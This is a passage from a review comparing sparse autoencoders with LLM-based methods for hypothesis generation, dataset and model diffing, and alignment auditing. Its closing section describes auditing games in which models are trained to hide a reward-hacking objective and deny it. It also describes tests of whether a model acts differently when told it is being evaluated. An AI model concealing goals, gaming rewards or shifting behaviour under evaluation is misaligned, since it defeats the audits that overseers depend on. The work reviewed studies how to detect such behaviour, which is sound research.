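Peng and colleagues argue for using SAEs mainly to find such unnamed concepts. They sort tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. A researcher supplies the concept when steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge or checking whether a name belongs to a basketball player, but is looking for one when asking what makes a headline attract clicks. They call a concept "unknown" when the researcher can't say beforehand that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Most people understand surprise, for example, but few could have said in advance that it predicts clicks.

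They argue that SAEs lose on known concepts because a reconstruction contains less information than the activations and because developers have trained language models to follow prompts. For unknown concepts, an SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts short enough to search and precise enough to interpret.

Peng and colleagues have softened their claim that sparse autoencoders should not be used to act on known concepts. They titled their 2025 preprint *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. The 2026 title omits the part about known concepts, and the text now describes results on them as increasingly positive. One of its examples is Arad and colleagues' steering study, but the selected latents in that study scored about half as high as prompting.

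The distinction fits the published results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after those results were available. It also doesn't settle which tool is best at finding unknown concepts. A researcher can show a language model some popular and unpopular headlines and ask how they differ, and Kantamneni and colleagues found the same stray punctuation with a plain linear probe as with their SAE. To support the claim for SAEs, researchers therefore need to show that they outperform these alternatives. The main evidence offered is HypotheSAEs, a method from a team with the same two lead researchers as the position paper.

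### From headlines to hypotheses

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) start with a collection of texts and an outcome for each. One collection comes from the website Upworthy, which tested several headlines for the same article by showing each visitor one at random. The researchers took the most and least clicked headlines from each test. The task is to predict which of the two got more clicks and explain why.

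They first use an OpenAI model to convert each headline into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text. They then train two small TopK autoencoders on these embeddings, one with 256 latents of which 8 can be active and one with 32 of which 4 can be active. They don't use click data in this step.

Next they look for latents that predict the winner. For headlines A and B they take the difference between the two sets of latent values, $\Delta z = z^A - z^B$, and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients $\beta$:

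$$\min_{\beta}\ \mathrm{loss}(y,\ \Delta z \cdot \beta) + \lambda \|\beta\|_1$$

They raise or lower $\lambda$ until exactly 20 latents have a nonzero coefficient.

GPT-4o then reads ten headlines on which a chosen latent is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and names a concept that separates them. It does this three times per latent. GPT-4o-mini applies each description to 200 more texts, and the researchers keep the one that best predicts which of those texts activate the latent strongly.

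The remaining steps don't use the SAE. GPT-4o-mini labels 4,400 unseen pairs for each of the 20 concepts, and a single regression on all 20 shows which of them predict the winner. Fifteen were significant, with p-values below 0.05 divided by 20. For example, headlines about being surprised or shocked won more often, and headlines with a question for the reader won less often. Individually the effects are weak, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58, but all 20 concepts together reach 0.693.

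Movva and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect that a good description of a predictive latent will itself be predictive. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent is active and $\hat Z$ be 1 when the text contains the described concept. The separation score $S(Z)$ is the difference in the average outcome between texts with $Z = 1$ and texts with $Z = 0$. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

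$$S(\hat Z) \ \ge\ S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z = 0],\ \Pr[Z = 0])}$$

Suppose a latent has a separation of 0.20, its description has precision and recall of 0.95, and both latent and concept are absent from 95% of texts. The description's separation is then at least $0.20 - 0.05/0.95$, or about 0.15. The actual descriptions had an average F1 of only 0.84. Since F1 is never below the smaller of precision and recall, the amount to subtract is typically 0.16 or more. Only one of the 15 significant headline hypotheses has a separation above 0.16. The inequality guarantees almost nothing for effects this small, so the evidence for them has to come from the test on unseen headlines.

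The quality of the descriptions still matters. On restaurant reviews, Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each of 20 latents ten times. The best descriptions together explained 76% of the variance in star ratings, and the worst explained 61%. For one latent, the description "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" predicted ratings, but a vaguer one about restaurants responding to complaints did not.

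### The rivals and their scores

The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with three published methods and had each method produce 20 hypotheses. BERTopic, a topic model, sorts the embeddings into clusters and has a language model label them. NLParam trains a neural network with a narrow layer to predict the outcome, then has a language model describe that layer's neurons. HypoGeniC uses no embeddings. It prompts a language model with labelled examples, then prompts it again with the examples its hypotheses predicted incorrectly.

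The table gives the number of significant hypotheses out of 20, followed by how well all 20 together predict the outcome on unseen data. The measure is AUC for headlines and for the speaker's party in US congressional speeches, and $R^2$ for Yelp star ratings.

| Method | Headlines | Yelp reviews | Congress | Significant, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 / 0.69 | 15 / 0.76 | 15 / 0.70 | 45 |
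| NLParam | 5 / 0.66 | 11 / 0.58 | 8 / 0.65 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 / 0.62 | 12 / 0.65 | 10 / 0.64 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 / 0.65 | 12 / 0.78 | 5 / 0.68 | 20 |

HypotheSAEs produced nearly twice as many significant hypotheses as its closest rival. Its lead in prediction is smaller, and HypoGeniC beat it on Yelp, though partly with hypotheses that restate the rating, such as disappointment with the overall dining experience. Six of HypotheSAEs' 15 significant Yelp hypotheses concern bad service or rude staff, so the count of significant hypotheses overstates the number of separate ideas.

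These methods differ from HypotheSAEs in several ways, so the table can't show what the SAE contributed. Reviewers for the International Conference on Machine Learning suggested testing the method without the SAE, and Movva and colleagues added those results, which are not in the March 2025 preprint. They replaced the SAE latents with raw embedding coordinates, principal components of the embeddings, or a 20-neuron network trained to predict the outcome, and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

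| What the language model described | Significant, of 60 | Average prediction | Average F1 of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 45 | 0.717 | 0.84 |
| Embedding coordinates | 30 | 0.706 | 0.55 |
| Trained 20-neuron network | 27 | 0.699 | 0.64 |
| Principal components | 23 | 0.697 | 0.55 |

Even with raw embedding coordinates, which need no training, the procedure produced more significant hypotheses than any of the three published rivals. HypotheSAEs produced 21 more than NLParam, of which 15 come from the SAE and six from the rest of the procedure. The SAE hardly improves prediction, but it gives the language model something it can describe accurately, which yields more distinct findings. On headlines, replacing the embedding with the full set of latents lowered AUC by 0.08, so the embedding is the better choice for someone who only wants to forecast clicks.

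Three computational social scientists outside the team then judged the significant hypotheses for headlines and Congress, without seeing them grouped by method. By majority vote, they found 24 of HypotheSAEs' 30 hypotheses helpful, 29 clear enough to apply, and 23 both. BERTopic came second with 7 that met both criteria, but it had only 11 significant hypotheses to rate. The pass rates are therefore 77% for HypotheSAEs and 64% for BERTopic, and most of the gap between 23 and 7 comes from HypotheSAEs having more significant hypotheses.

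Movva and colleagues gave the rival methods a generous budget of up to 50 times HypotheSAEs' cost and running time. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29, against $69.92 for NLParam, $11.02 for HypoGeniC and $0.19 for BERTopic. A version of HypotheSAEs that skips the check on descriptions cost $0.15 and did nearly as well. But the comparison put HypoGeniC at a disadvantage, because it generated hypotheses with its default model, GPT-4o-mini, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to write descriptions.

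### SAEs as topic models

An SAE trained on whole-text embeddings does much the same job as a topic model, and one can argue that it is one. Suppose each embedding is a weighted sum of topic directions plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the weights can't be negative, and large weights are exponentially unlikely, at a rate $\tau$. The most probable weights $z$ for a given embedding $x$ are then the ones that minimise

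$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + 2\sigma^2\tau\,\|z\|_1$$

which is the L1 loss of an ordinary sparse autoencoder with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\tau$. A TopK autoencoder swaps the exponential assumption for a limit on how many topics a text can have. The encoder only approximates the best weights, because it computes them in a single pass.

On this view BERTopic and HypotheSAEs are both topic models, and the question is which is better. BERTopic assigns each text one topic, while an SAE assigns it several latents. Movva and colleagues tested both on collections where the correct answer was known, because the outcome was defined as whether a text belonged to any of a few human-assigned categories. On bills before Congress the two had similar F1 scores, 0.67 for HypotheSAEs and 0.65 for BERTopic, and an LLM judge rated BERTopic's descriptions closer to the true categories. On Wikipedia articles in five categories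 HypotheSAEs scored higher, 0.58 to 0.48.

BERTopic did worst on headlines, where one of its 20 hypotheses was significant. Both headlines in a pair advertise the same article, so they usually differ in wording rather than subject. Clustering by subject captures little of that difference, whereas an SAE represents each headline with a few latents, which can also capture tone or a question mark. The comparison didn't include a topic model that gives each text several topics, which would be the closest alternative to an SAE.

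### True findings and better findings

A hypothesis that holds up on unseen data might also be found without an SAE. For example, HypotheSAEs, NLParam and HypoGeniC all found that headlines phrased as questions get fewer clicks. Because all three found it, this is probably true, but it isn't a reason to prefer SAEs. Only HypotheSAEs found that headlines about the environment get fewer clicks.

Movva and colleagues also checked, on two datasets, whether their hypotheses add anything to earlier research. Economists had compiled 300 phrases that mark Republican or Democratic speakers. Counting those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the 33 remained significant when the regression included the phrases. The hypotheses are also easier to understand. For example, the phrase list has "oil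 companies" as a Democratic marker, while the hypothesis is that Democrats criticise them. For headlines, five hypotheses from an earlier study that used a language model had an AUC of 0.59, and adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised it to 0.70. Adding hypotheses from another run of a language model might also have raised the AUC in both cases.

The speeches also show that a finding can hold on unseen data and still mislead. HypotheSAEs' strongest Republican marker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", a procedural request. BERTopic found much the same thing for 19 cents. Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, point out that the phrase is associated with whichever party holds the majority, and that the effect reverses in other sessions. All of Movva and colleagues' speeches come from the Congress of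 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers. The held-out speeches came from the same two years, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) separates generation from testing more strictly. It uses an SAE trained on an outside collection, so the concepts aren't created from the data used to test them, and it tests the whole large set of concepts with formal statistics. This guards against chance findings, but it wouldn't have caught the unanimous-consent problem either, since that association is real in the data.

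### Telling the method what to control for

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, address this kind of confusion by letting the researcher name background variables, or covariates. They keep the HypotheSAEs pipeline and change only the step that selects latents. In one version they sort texts into groups by covariate and subtract each group's averages from the latent values and from the outcome:

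$$\tilde z_{i,m} = z_{i,m} - \bar z_m^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y^{(g_i)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the group of text $i$ and $m$ indexes the latents. This version selects latents based on differences within groups, and it gives texts from small groups extra weight so that large groups don't dominate. It fails when an effect has opposite signs in different groups. The second version handles such cases by adding the product of each latent and each covariate to the regression, so it can select a latent that predicts the outcome in only one group.

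They tested both on artificial collections of congressional bills. In the first two columns below, the aim was to recover the differences within social policy, which made up half or a fifth of one collection. In the third, every difference reversed after 2011. A score of 1 means an LLM judge considered each recovered hypothesis the same as the true one, and 0.5 means the judge considered them only related.

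| Method | Half social policy | A fifth | Reversal after 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model shown the right texts | 0.750 | 0.723 | 0.716 |
| SAE, group averages removed and reweighted | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.448 |
| SAE, with products | 0.407 | 0.357 | 0.600 |
| Plain HypotheSAEs selection | 0.557 | 0.393 | 0.484 |
| Language model shown random texts | 0.280 | 0.347 | 0.418 |
| Language model prompted directly | 0.323 | 0.067 | 0.210 |
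| Same, with covariates in the prompt | 0.330 | 0.057 | 0.224 |

Each version does well in the situation it was designed for and poorly in the other, so the researcher has to guess which situation applies. Plain HypotheSAEs loses some points for reporting true differences in subjects nobody asked about.

Results on real data are more modest. Four experts, two for each of two collections, rated the hypotheses that only one of the two methods found. Those from the covariate method averaged 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, and those from plain HypotheSAEs averaged 2.50. Each average covers ten ratings of five hypotheses, so the gap is six rating points in total. On congressional speeches, the covariate separated policy talk from procedural talk, but the unanimous-consent hypothesis appeared in both methods' lists. Exposing it would require a covariate for which party held the majority, and that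 never varied in these speeches.

Xu and colleagues chose SAEs because the latents are fixed before selection begins, so any regression can choose among them. Embedding coordinates and BERTopic clusters also have this property, but Xu and colleagues include neither as a baseline.

### Newer language models as rivals

The same experiment partly tests whether HypotheSAEs still beats prompting with better models. GPT-4.1 wrote the hypotheses for the direct prompts, and using GPT-5.4, a stronger reasoning model, brought no consistent improvement. Plain HypotheSAEs scored higher than direct prompting in every column.

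Direct prompting is a weak baseline here, though. In two of the three columns it did worse than a reference in which GPT-4.1 saw 20 texts split into two arbitrary halves, which can't reveal anything about the real difference. The plain SAE was only slightly ahead of that reference in those columns. On the other measure, the F1 between marked texts, prompting with covariates scored 0.410 in the balanced case and the plain SAE 0.394. The prompts also contained at most 100 texts from each collection of 1,200. Xu and colleagues have therefore shown that a single prompt with a sample of texts is a bad way to find narrow differences, but not that SAEs beat a better-organised use of the same model.

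Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, organised the comparison better. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and asked how its play changed during training. For the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the game transcripts in two stages and Claude Opus 4.5 drew hypotheses from the summaries. For the SAE method, they took latents from a ready-made SAE for one of Google's Gemma models, kept those that rose or fell with training, and had a language model describe them. They also had a language model group related latents. To test a hypothesis, they gave LLM judges one extract from early in training and one from late, and measured whether knowing the hypothesis helped the judges tell which was which.

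Three of the 14 hypotheses from summaries helped significantly, compared with nine of 20 from single latents and 26 of 29 from grouped latents. The gap between summaries and single latents could easily be luck, since the SAE would lead by this much about one time in seven if both sources were equally good. The lead of the grouped latents is too large to explain that way, but the test suits them. Each extract was 250 tokens long and a game about 50,000, so few extracts could show the long-term strategies that the summary hypotheses described, such as proposing a pact while planning to attack the same ally. Yan and colleagues had also chosen the latents by their correlation with training, but did not filter the summary hypotheses this way.

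In Yan and colleagues' studies with people, three Diplomacy specialists rated the grouped latents and the summary hypotheses highly. But when the researchers tested whether hypotheses helped people with a task, only some of the SAE hypotheses did. Even SAE features that seemed interesting could be "worse than useless", as were most of the language model's hypotheses. This makes the helpfulness ratings in the HypotheSAEs study weaker evidence, because they recorded whether experts thought they would want to explore a hypothesis, not whether it helped them with a task.

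Sengupta and colleagues give the language model the most freedom. In their system, ExperiGen, one LLM agent proposes a hypothesis and another writes code to test it, adds controls and reports back so the first can refine it. They report two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods, with predictions 7 to 17 points better across ten tasks. Data scientists who reviewed the results by hand found that under 5% of ExperiGen's discoveries were false, compared with 20–25% for the earlier methods. Sengupta and colleagues also had a consumer company run an experiment on one set of hypotheses, about what makes people fill in a sign-up form, and measured an effect of +344%. The experiment is a far better check of whether the hypotheses are true than a held-out regression, but it doesn't show that ExperiGen is better than other methods, because the company didn't test hypotheses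 from any of them.

The advantage that Movva and colleagues reported for HypotheSAEs in 2025 has therefore held against simple prompting in tests where the prompting was weak. In Sengupta and colleagues' figures, it did not hold against agents that test their own guesses. Each group was evaluating a method it had invented, HypotheSAEs in the first case and ExperiGen in the second. ExperiGen is also not a simple baseline. It has a language model label the data for each new concept, the same step that made NLParam and HypoGeniC expensive, while an SAE computes all its latents in one inexpensive pass. A researcher with hundreds of thousands of documents and a few dollars still has good reason to start with HypotheSAEs or BERTopic. The case for the SAE is much weaker for a researcher with a few thousand documents and money for an agent.

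## Describing how datasets differ: SAEs against LLM-written summaries

HypotheSAEs needs an outcome to predict, such as clicks, but often a researcher has only two collections of text and wants to know how they differ. For example, a company might want to know how its new chatbot's answers differ from its old one's, without knowing what to look for. This task is called dataset diffing. The obvious alternative to using an SAE is to have a language model read both collections and summarise the differences.

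The main case for SAEs comes from Jiang, Sun and colleagues' *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The project's first write-up, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, came out in August 2025. Two of the paper's co-authors, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, supervised the project. They had also co-authored Smith and colleagues' 2025 post giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. A commenter on that post had thought it unclear whether SAEs were better at generating hypotheses than other techniques, particularly those that need neither access to a model's internals nor a large upfront investment.

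### Turning documents into lists of concepts

Jiang and colleagues pass each document through a "reader" model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and record which latents become active in a ready-made SAE from Goodfire. The SAE has 65,536 latents, of which 61,521 come with descriptions. For each latent, they keep its highest value on any token, which turns a document of any length into one long vector of concepts that they call an SAE embedding. As in the search for misleading cues, one SAE can be used on text from any source, including the output of any chatbot.

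Diffing considers only whether each latent is active in an answer. Suppose a latent for requests for clarification is active in 300 of 1,000 answers from one chatbot and in 100 of 1,000 from another. The difference in frequency is 30% minus 10%, or 20 percentage points. When there are several other chatbots, the researchers subtract the highest frequency among them, so a large difference means the habit is much more common in the first chatbot than in any of the others. If a third chatbot had the latent in 250 of 1,000 answers, the difference would shrink to 5 points.

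The researchers take up to 200 latents with the largest differences and have a language model rewrite their descriptions, using documents on which each latent is active or inactive. The model then merges the descriptions into at most ten hypotheses. An LLM judge checks every answer for the property each hypothesis describes. A hypothesis counts as valid if the judge finds the property more often in one collection than in the other, by more than one percentage point.

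### Two ways of asking a language model

Both baselines adapt VibeCheck, a method whose lead author, Lisa Dunlap, is also on Jiang and colleagues' team. Gemini 2.5 Flash first reads the chatbots' answers to the same prompt and lists the differences. In one baseline, Gemini then summarises these lists in batches of 100 prompts and condenses the summaries into at most ten hypotheses. In the other, an embedding model turns each difference into a vector, an algorithm sorts the vectors into ten clusters, and Gemini labels each cluster from the five differences nearest its centre.

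Jiang and colleagues first tested the SAE on collections whose differences they knew. They compared film descriptions of one genre with descriptions of other genres, and ordinary chatbot answers with answers in a different tone. GPT-5 scored how well the top five latents matched the true difference, on a scale from 0 to 1. The SAE averaged 0.75 on genres and 0.80 on tones. A baseline that simply prompted GPT-5 for the main difference scored 0.90 and 0.78, which the paper reports only in an appendix. The SAE's test also seems easier, because the scoring instructions gave credit for the closest match among several answers, and the baseline gave only one sentence.

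The researchers then studied differences that nobody had planted. They looked for what set each of three recent models apart from nine others. They also compared LLaVA-Next, a model that handles images, with Vicuna-7B, the text model it was built on. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, or that it was deployed in production, and compared its answers to programming problems with those it gave without either message.

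We calculated the averages below from the paper's full list of valid hypotheses. Each entry is the average verified difference in percentage points, with the number of valid hypotheses in brackets.

| Comparison | SAE | LLM, summarised | LLM, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 against nine models | 32.9 (4) | 10.7 (3) | 14.7 (5) |
| GPT-OSS-120B against nine models | 22.4 (4) | 7.1 (5) | 16.6 (5) |
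| Gemini 2.5 Pro against nine models | 26.1 (2) | 7.6 (1) | 13.1 (1) |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 5.9 (4) | 3.7 (6) | 3.3 (4) |
| "Deployed" message against none | 16.0 (5) | 11.9 (8) | 10.0 (10) |
| "Evaluated" message against none | 18.6 (6) | 8.5 (9) | 13.8 (9) |

The SAE has the highest average in every row, but part of its lead arises because adding small, true differences to a method's list lowers its average. With the "deployed" message, the clustering baseline's five largest differences average 15.6 points, almost the same as the SAE's five, and the baseline found five more. In comparisons of only two sets of answers, the SAE produced 15 valid hypotheses in total and each baseline produced 23.

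The SAE's advantage is more convincing when one model is compared with nine others. In that setting, the SAE had a higher share of valid hypotheses, and its hypotheses together identified more of the target model's answers. In the two-way comparisons, its share of valid hypotheses was similar, and its coverage of the target model's answers was similar or slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a language model struggles to describe a trait concisely and keep it specific to one model out of ten. The SAE's list of concepts is fixed in advance, so a distinctive one can be found by counting. However, the clustering baseline also found the SAE's largest difference for Grok 4, its habit of ending with an offer of more help, and measured it at 46.1 points against the SAE's 46.3.

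### Large differences and interesting ones

A large difference is not always worth knowing about. One SAE hypothesis about the "evaluated" message is that Gemini more often uses the word "The" when introducing a problem statement, and the judge confirmed this with a difference of 18.8 points. A hypothesis from the summarising baseline, that Gemini more often explores alternative approaches before settling on one, had a difference of only 5.45 points. Most people who want to know how a model behaves under evaluation would prefer the second finding.

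The judge is instructed to answer "no" when unsure, which may widen the gap because it is easier to be sure that a text contains a particular phrase than that its reasoning is flawed. Jiang and colleagues note that SAE hypotheses tend to describe finer details, while the language model's hypotheses tend to describe broader qualities. The judge can therefore be right about every hypothesis and still give lower numbers to the kind that language models write.

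Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, identify a further problem with the measure. It mixes up how often a property appears with how reliably it points to the right model. Let $f$ be the share of prompts on which either model shows the property more strongly, and $a$ the share of those on which the hypothesis names the right model. The net difference is then

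$$f a - f(1 - a) = f(2a - 1)$$

A property has a net difference of 10 points if it appears on 10% of prompts and always points to the right model, or if it appears on every prompt and points to the right model 55% of the time. Net difference therefore doesn't distinguish what could be a rare but dangerous habit from a property that is barely better than chance.

Kempf and colleagues therefore measured frequency and accuracy separately on 500 held-out prompts. They also had three language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was. Their SAE method follows Jiang and colleagues' but adds the user's prompt to give the reader model context. Their baseline has a language model list the differences between paired answers, cluster them and summarise each cluster.

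Kempf and colleagues ran both methods on three pairs of models, and the two scored about the same on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract, and the judge accepted them more often when they were tested on the data that had produced them. For example, when Google released a preview of a new Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that it used more tables. The language model's hypothesis was that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE's was about the characters that draw a table. The researchers then searched the answers directly and found tables in 13.9% of the preview's answers, up from 0.7%.

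Each method also missed some differences. In a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE identified finance-specific habits, such as promoting aggressive growth strategies. Neither could detect a difference that hardly showed in the answers, such as a fine-tuned model's unstated assumption about the user's gender.

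Nanda is an author of both papers, so Kempf and colleagues' study is not a fully independent replication, though he had no obvious reason to want the SAE to do badly. The two papers mostly agree where they overlap. All of Kempf and colleagues' experiments compared two models, where Jiang and colleagues had already found that the SAE had little advantage in validity or coverage. Kempf and colleagues didn't compare one model with many, where the SAE did best, so that result has been compared only with the original baselines.

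### What the cost figure counts

Jiang and colleagues say that the language-model baselines cost two to eight times as much as the SAE. They measured cost in tokens processed.

| Comparison | SAE | LLM, summarised | LLM, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| "Deployed" or "evaluated" message against none | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

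The eightfold saving applies only to the comparisons with nine models, where the researchers compute each answer's SAE embedding once and reuse it, while the baselines process the answers again for every comparison. In the other rows the saving is roughly twofold. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because most of the SAE's tokens in the first and last rows go through Llama 3.3 70B and the baselines' go through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two models may have different prices per token.

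The figures exclude the cost of training the SAE, which matters to a team that can't use an existing one. Suppose, for illustration, that tokens cost $1 per million and training an SAE costs $100,000. The SAE saves about $22 on a job the size of the first row, so it would take roughly 4,600 such jobs to recover the training cost. If tokens then became ten times cheaper, the saving would fall to about $2.20 per job, and recovering the $100,000 already spent would take about 46,000 jobs.

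### Concepts that appear together

Jiang and colleagues also used SAE embeddings to find pairs of concepts that turn up in the same documents more often than chance would predict. This can expose a bias or an accident in training data. They score each pair of latents by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). Let $P(i)$ be the share of documents in which latent $i$ is active and $P(i,j)$ the share in which both are. Then

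$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

The score is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always appear together. Suppose that, of 1,000 documents, 10 are in Croatian and 20 contain emojis, including all 10 Croatian ones. The ratio inside the upper logarithm is $0.01 / (0.01 \times 0.02) = 50$, so the NPMI is $\log 50 / \log 100$, or 0.85. If 500 documents contained emojis, the overlap would be much less surprising, so the ratio would be only 2 and the NPMI 0.15. The researchers keep pairs with a high NPMI whose descriptions have dissimilar meanings, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

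The method was tested by hiding ten generated texts at a time among 990 ordinary ones. Some hidden texts were in Croatian with many emojis, some explained baseball in slang, and some gave conservative views on economics in an academic tone. The SAE recovered these planted pairs of traits. The language model, which read all 1,000 texts and could name up to ten correlations, found them only some of the time. Reshuffling the texts could change its answer, even at the setting that should make its output least random.

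The language model was inconsistent in a larger test with 10,000 texts. The researchers split the texts into ten batches and counted the batches in which the model detected each pattern. When 1% of the texts carried the pattern, it detected the slang in all ten batches, the conservative slant in six, the academic tone in two and the emojis in one. When 0.2% did, it detected only one pattern, in one batch.

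The SAE did not have to meet the same standard, however. The language model had to include the planted pattern among its ten answers. The SAE succeeded if latents related to the pattern appeared among the pairs that passed the thresholds, and the researchers picked out the relevant pairs with keywords they chose knowing what they had planted. The 61,521 labelled latents form about 1.9 billion possible pairs, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to look through the top ones. Pooling the language model's ten lists would also have turned up every pattern planted in at least 0.5% of the texts, though among up to 100 suggestions.

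When an LLM judge checked the pairs discovered in real internet comments and web text, the SAE's pairs generally had a higher verified NPMI than the language model's. The setup also favors the SAE, because the researchers selected its pairs for high NPMI but asked the language model to include correlations "even if small".

The most useful result came from the data that the Allen Institute for AI used to train its chatbot Tulu 3. Math prompts in the data were associated with latents for "hope" in the responses, because many of the responses contained the words "I hope it is correct". The researchers tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned this habit and partly carried it over to programming questions. The LLM used for comparison had not found the pattern. But the researchers didn't try counting repeated phrases, which might also have revealed it.

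### Sorting and searching

In clustering and retrieval, the baselines were mainly dense embeddings, the kind of vector HypotheSAEs trains its autoencoders on. Dense embeddings are good at grouping texts by subject, but their individual coordinates have no meaning, so a user can't easily use them to group texts by style instead. With an SAE embedding, the user can keep only the latents whose descriptions mention style.

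Jiang and colleagues measured the similarity of two documents as the number of SAE latents active in both, divided by the number active in either. On 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, dense embeddings produced clusters about money, time and counting objects. Telling an embedding model to group by reasoning style gave nearly the same clusters. The SAE latents produced one cluster of solutions that used words such as "first" and "then", another that used "so" and "since", and a third with more direct calculations.

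These clusters are new, but less distinct than those from the dense embedding. The researchers gave a language model only the cluster descriptions and asked it to assign each solution to a cluster. On average, it chose the original cluster for 68% of the solutions in each SAE cluster and 78% of those in each dense embedding cluster. On tweets that people had already sorted by sentiment or emotion, neither method reproduced the human categories. The researchers also did not compare the SAE with a language model that labels each solution's style directly, which is the natural baseline for someone who already knows that style is what matters.

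The retrieval task was to find texts with a given property, such as answers that get stuck in a loop. Searching for this with a dense embedding tends to return texts about loops, whereas the SAE has latents that are active on repetitive text itself. The strongest baseline uses a language model to write phrases that a matching text might contain, then searches for texts with similar OpenAI embeddings.

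The researchers scored each ranking by average precision. If only two texts are relevant and they rank first and fourth, precision is 1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, which averages to 0.75. The table gives the mean over all queries for each collection of 10,000 texts.

| Texts | OpenAI embedding with LLM phrases | SAE | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
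| Chatbot answers | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| Web text | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE is clearly ahead on three collections, behind on one and about level on two. Combining the methods works best on almost every collection, which suggests that they find different texts. The SAE's lead disappears when a language model reorders the top 50 results from each method. Before reordering, an average of 76% of the SAE's top ten results were relevant, compared with 73% for the embedding. Afterwards, both averaged 86%.

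### How a win can lapse

As in that last result, an SAE can lose its advantage when the language model is good enough to correct the weaker method's mistakes. It can also lose it to a better baseline, as with Kempf and colleagues, whose competitive baseline was essentially a more careful version of the one that had lost. A cost advantage can also stop mattering if tokens become so cheap that few people care about halving what they spend on them.

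Several of Jiang and colleagues' findings might not hold after such changes. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash mainly for its price, and gave it texts in batches of 1,000 because it couldn't process more at once. A model that can read more, or write code to check its guesses by counting, might detect the planted correlations reliably. The GPT-5 prompt's better result on film genres suggests this is possible, though that task was easier.

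Better language models would also help the SAE method, because they write the descriptions, merge them into hypotheses and judge the results. But they can't add a concept that the SAE lacks. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their tests with smaller SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the SAE with about 16,000 latents recovered none of the planted correlations and had no latent for Croatian or Slavic text. Upgrading the reader model means training or finding another SAE, whereas someone who relies on a language model can switch to a newer one as soon as it is released. Goodfire's service also accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the researchers used only shorter texts.

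The best argument for the SAE is still that a single pass covers concepts nobody has thought to look for. This matters most when there are many collections to compare, so the comparison of one model with nine is the most important result to repeat with a stronger language model and Kempf and colleagues' baseline.

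## Auditing a model for hidden behaviour: internal tools against black-box methods

Comparing two collections of text can only reveal habits that show up in the text. A developer may also worry about a behaviour that a model rarely displays and denies when asked, such as a bias towards one country's interests. Researchers call the search for such behaviours alignment auditing, and they use two kinds of tool. Black-box tools use only a model's input and output text. White-box tools, including SAEs, read or change the model's activations.

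Auditing looks like a natural new use for SAEs, because the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for. A member of the DeepMind team that had deprioritized SAE research told Marks he was particularly excited about this sort of debugging task, partly because of an exercise Marks had helped run.

That exercise was an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a concealed objective, habit or piece of knowledge, and usually trains it further not to reveal the secret. Another group then tries to find it. Unlike in a real audit, somebody knows the right answer and can score the attempt.

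### Human teams and a search of the training data

In the auditing game that Marks and others ran in 2025, the model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it. The main rival to SAEs in the game was semantic search over the training data, which lets an auditor search for anything that seems odd about the model and read the matching documents. Strong baselines like this one persuaded Marks that people need interpretability less often than he had thought.

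The semantic search baseline requires the training data, which the developer has but outside auditors usually don't. Those auditors usually can't run an SAE on the model either, because they generally get only black-box access before a release. An SAE could therefore beat semantic search only for people who have a model's weights but not its training data, such as someone examining a model that another company has published.

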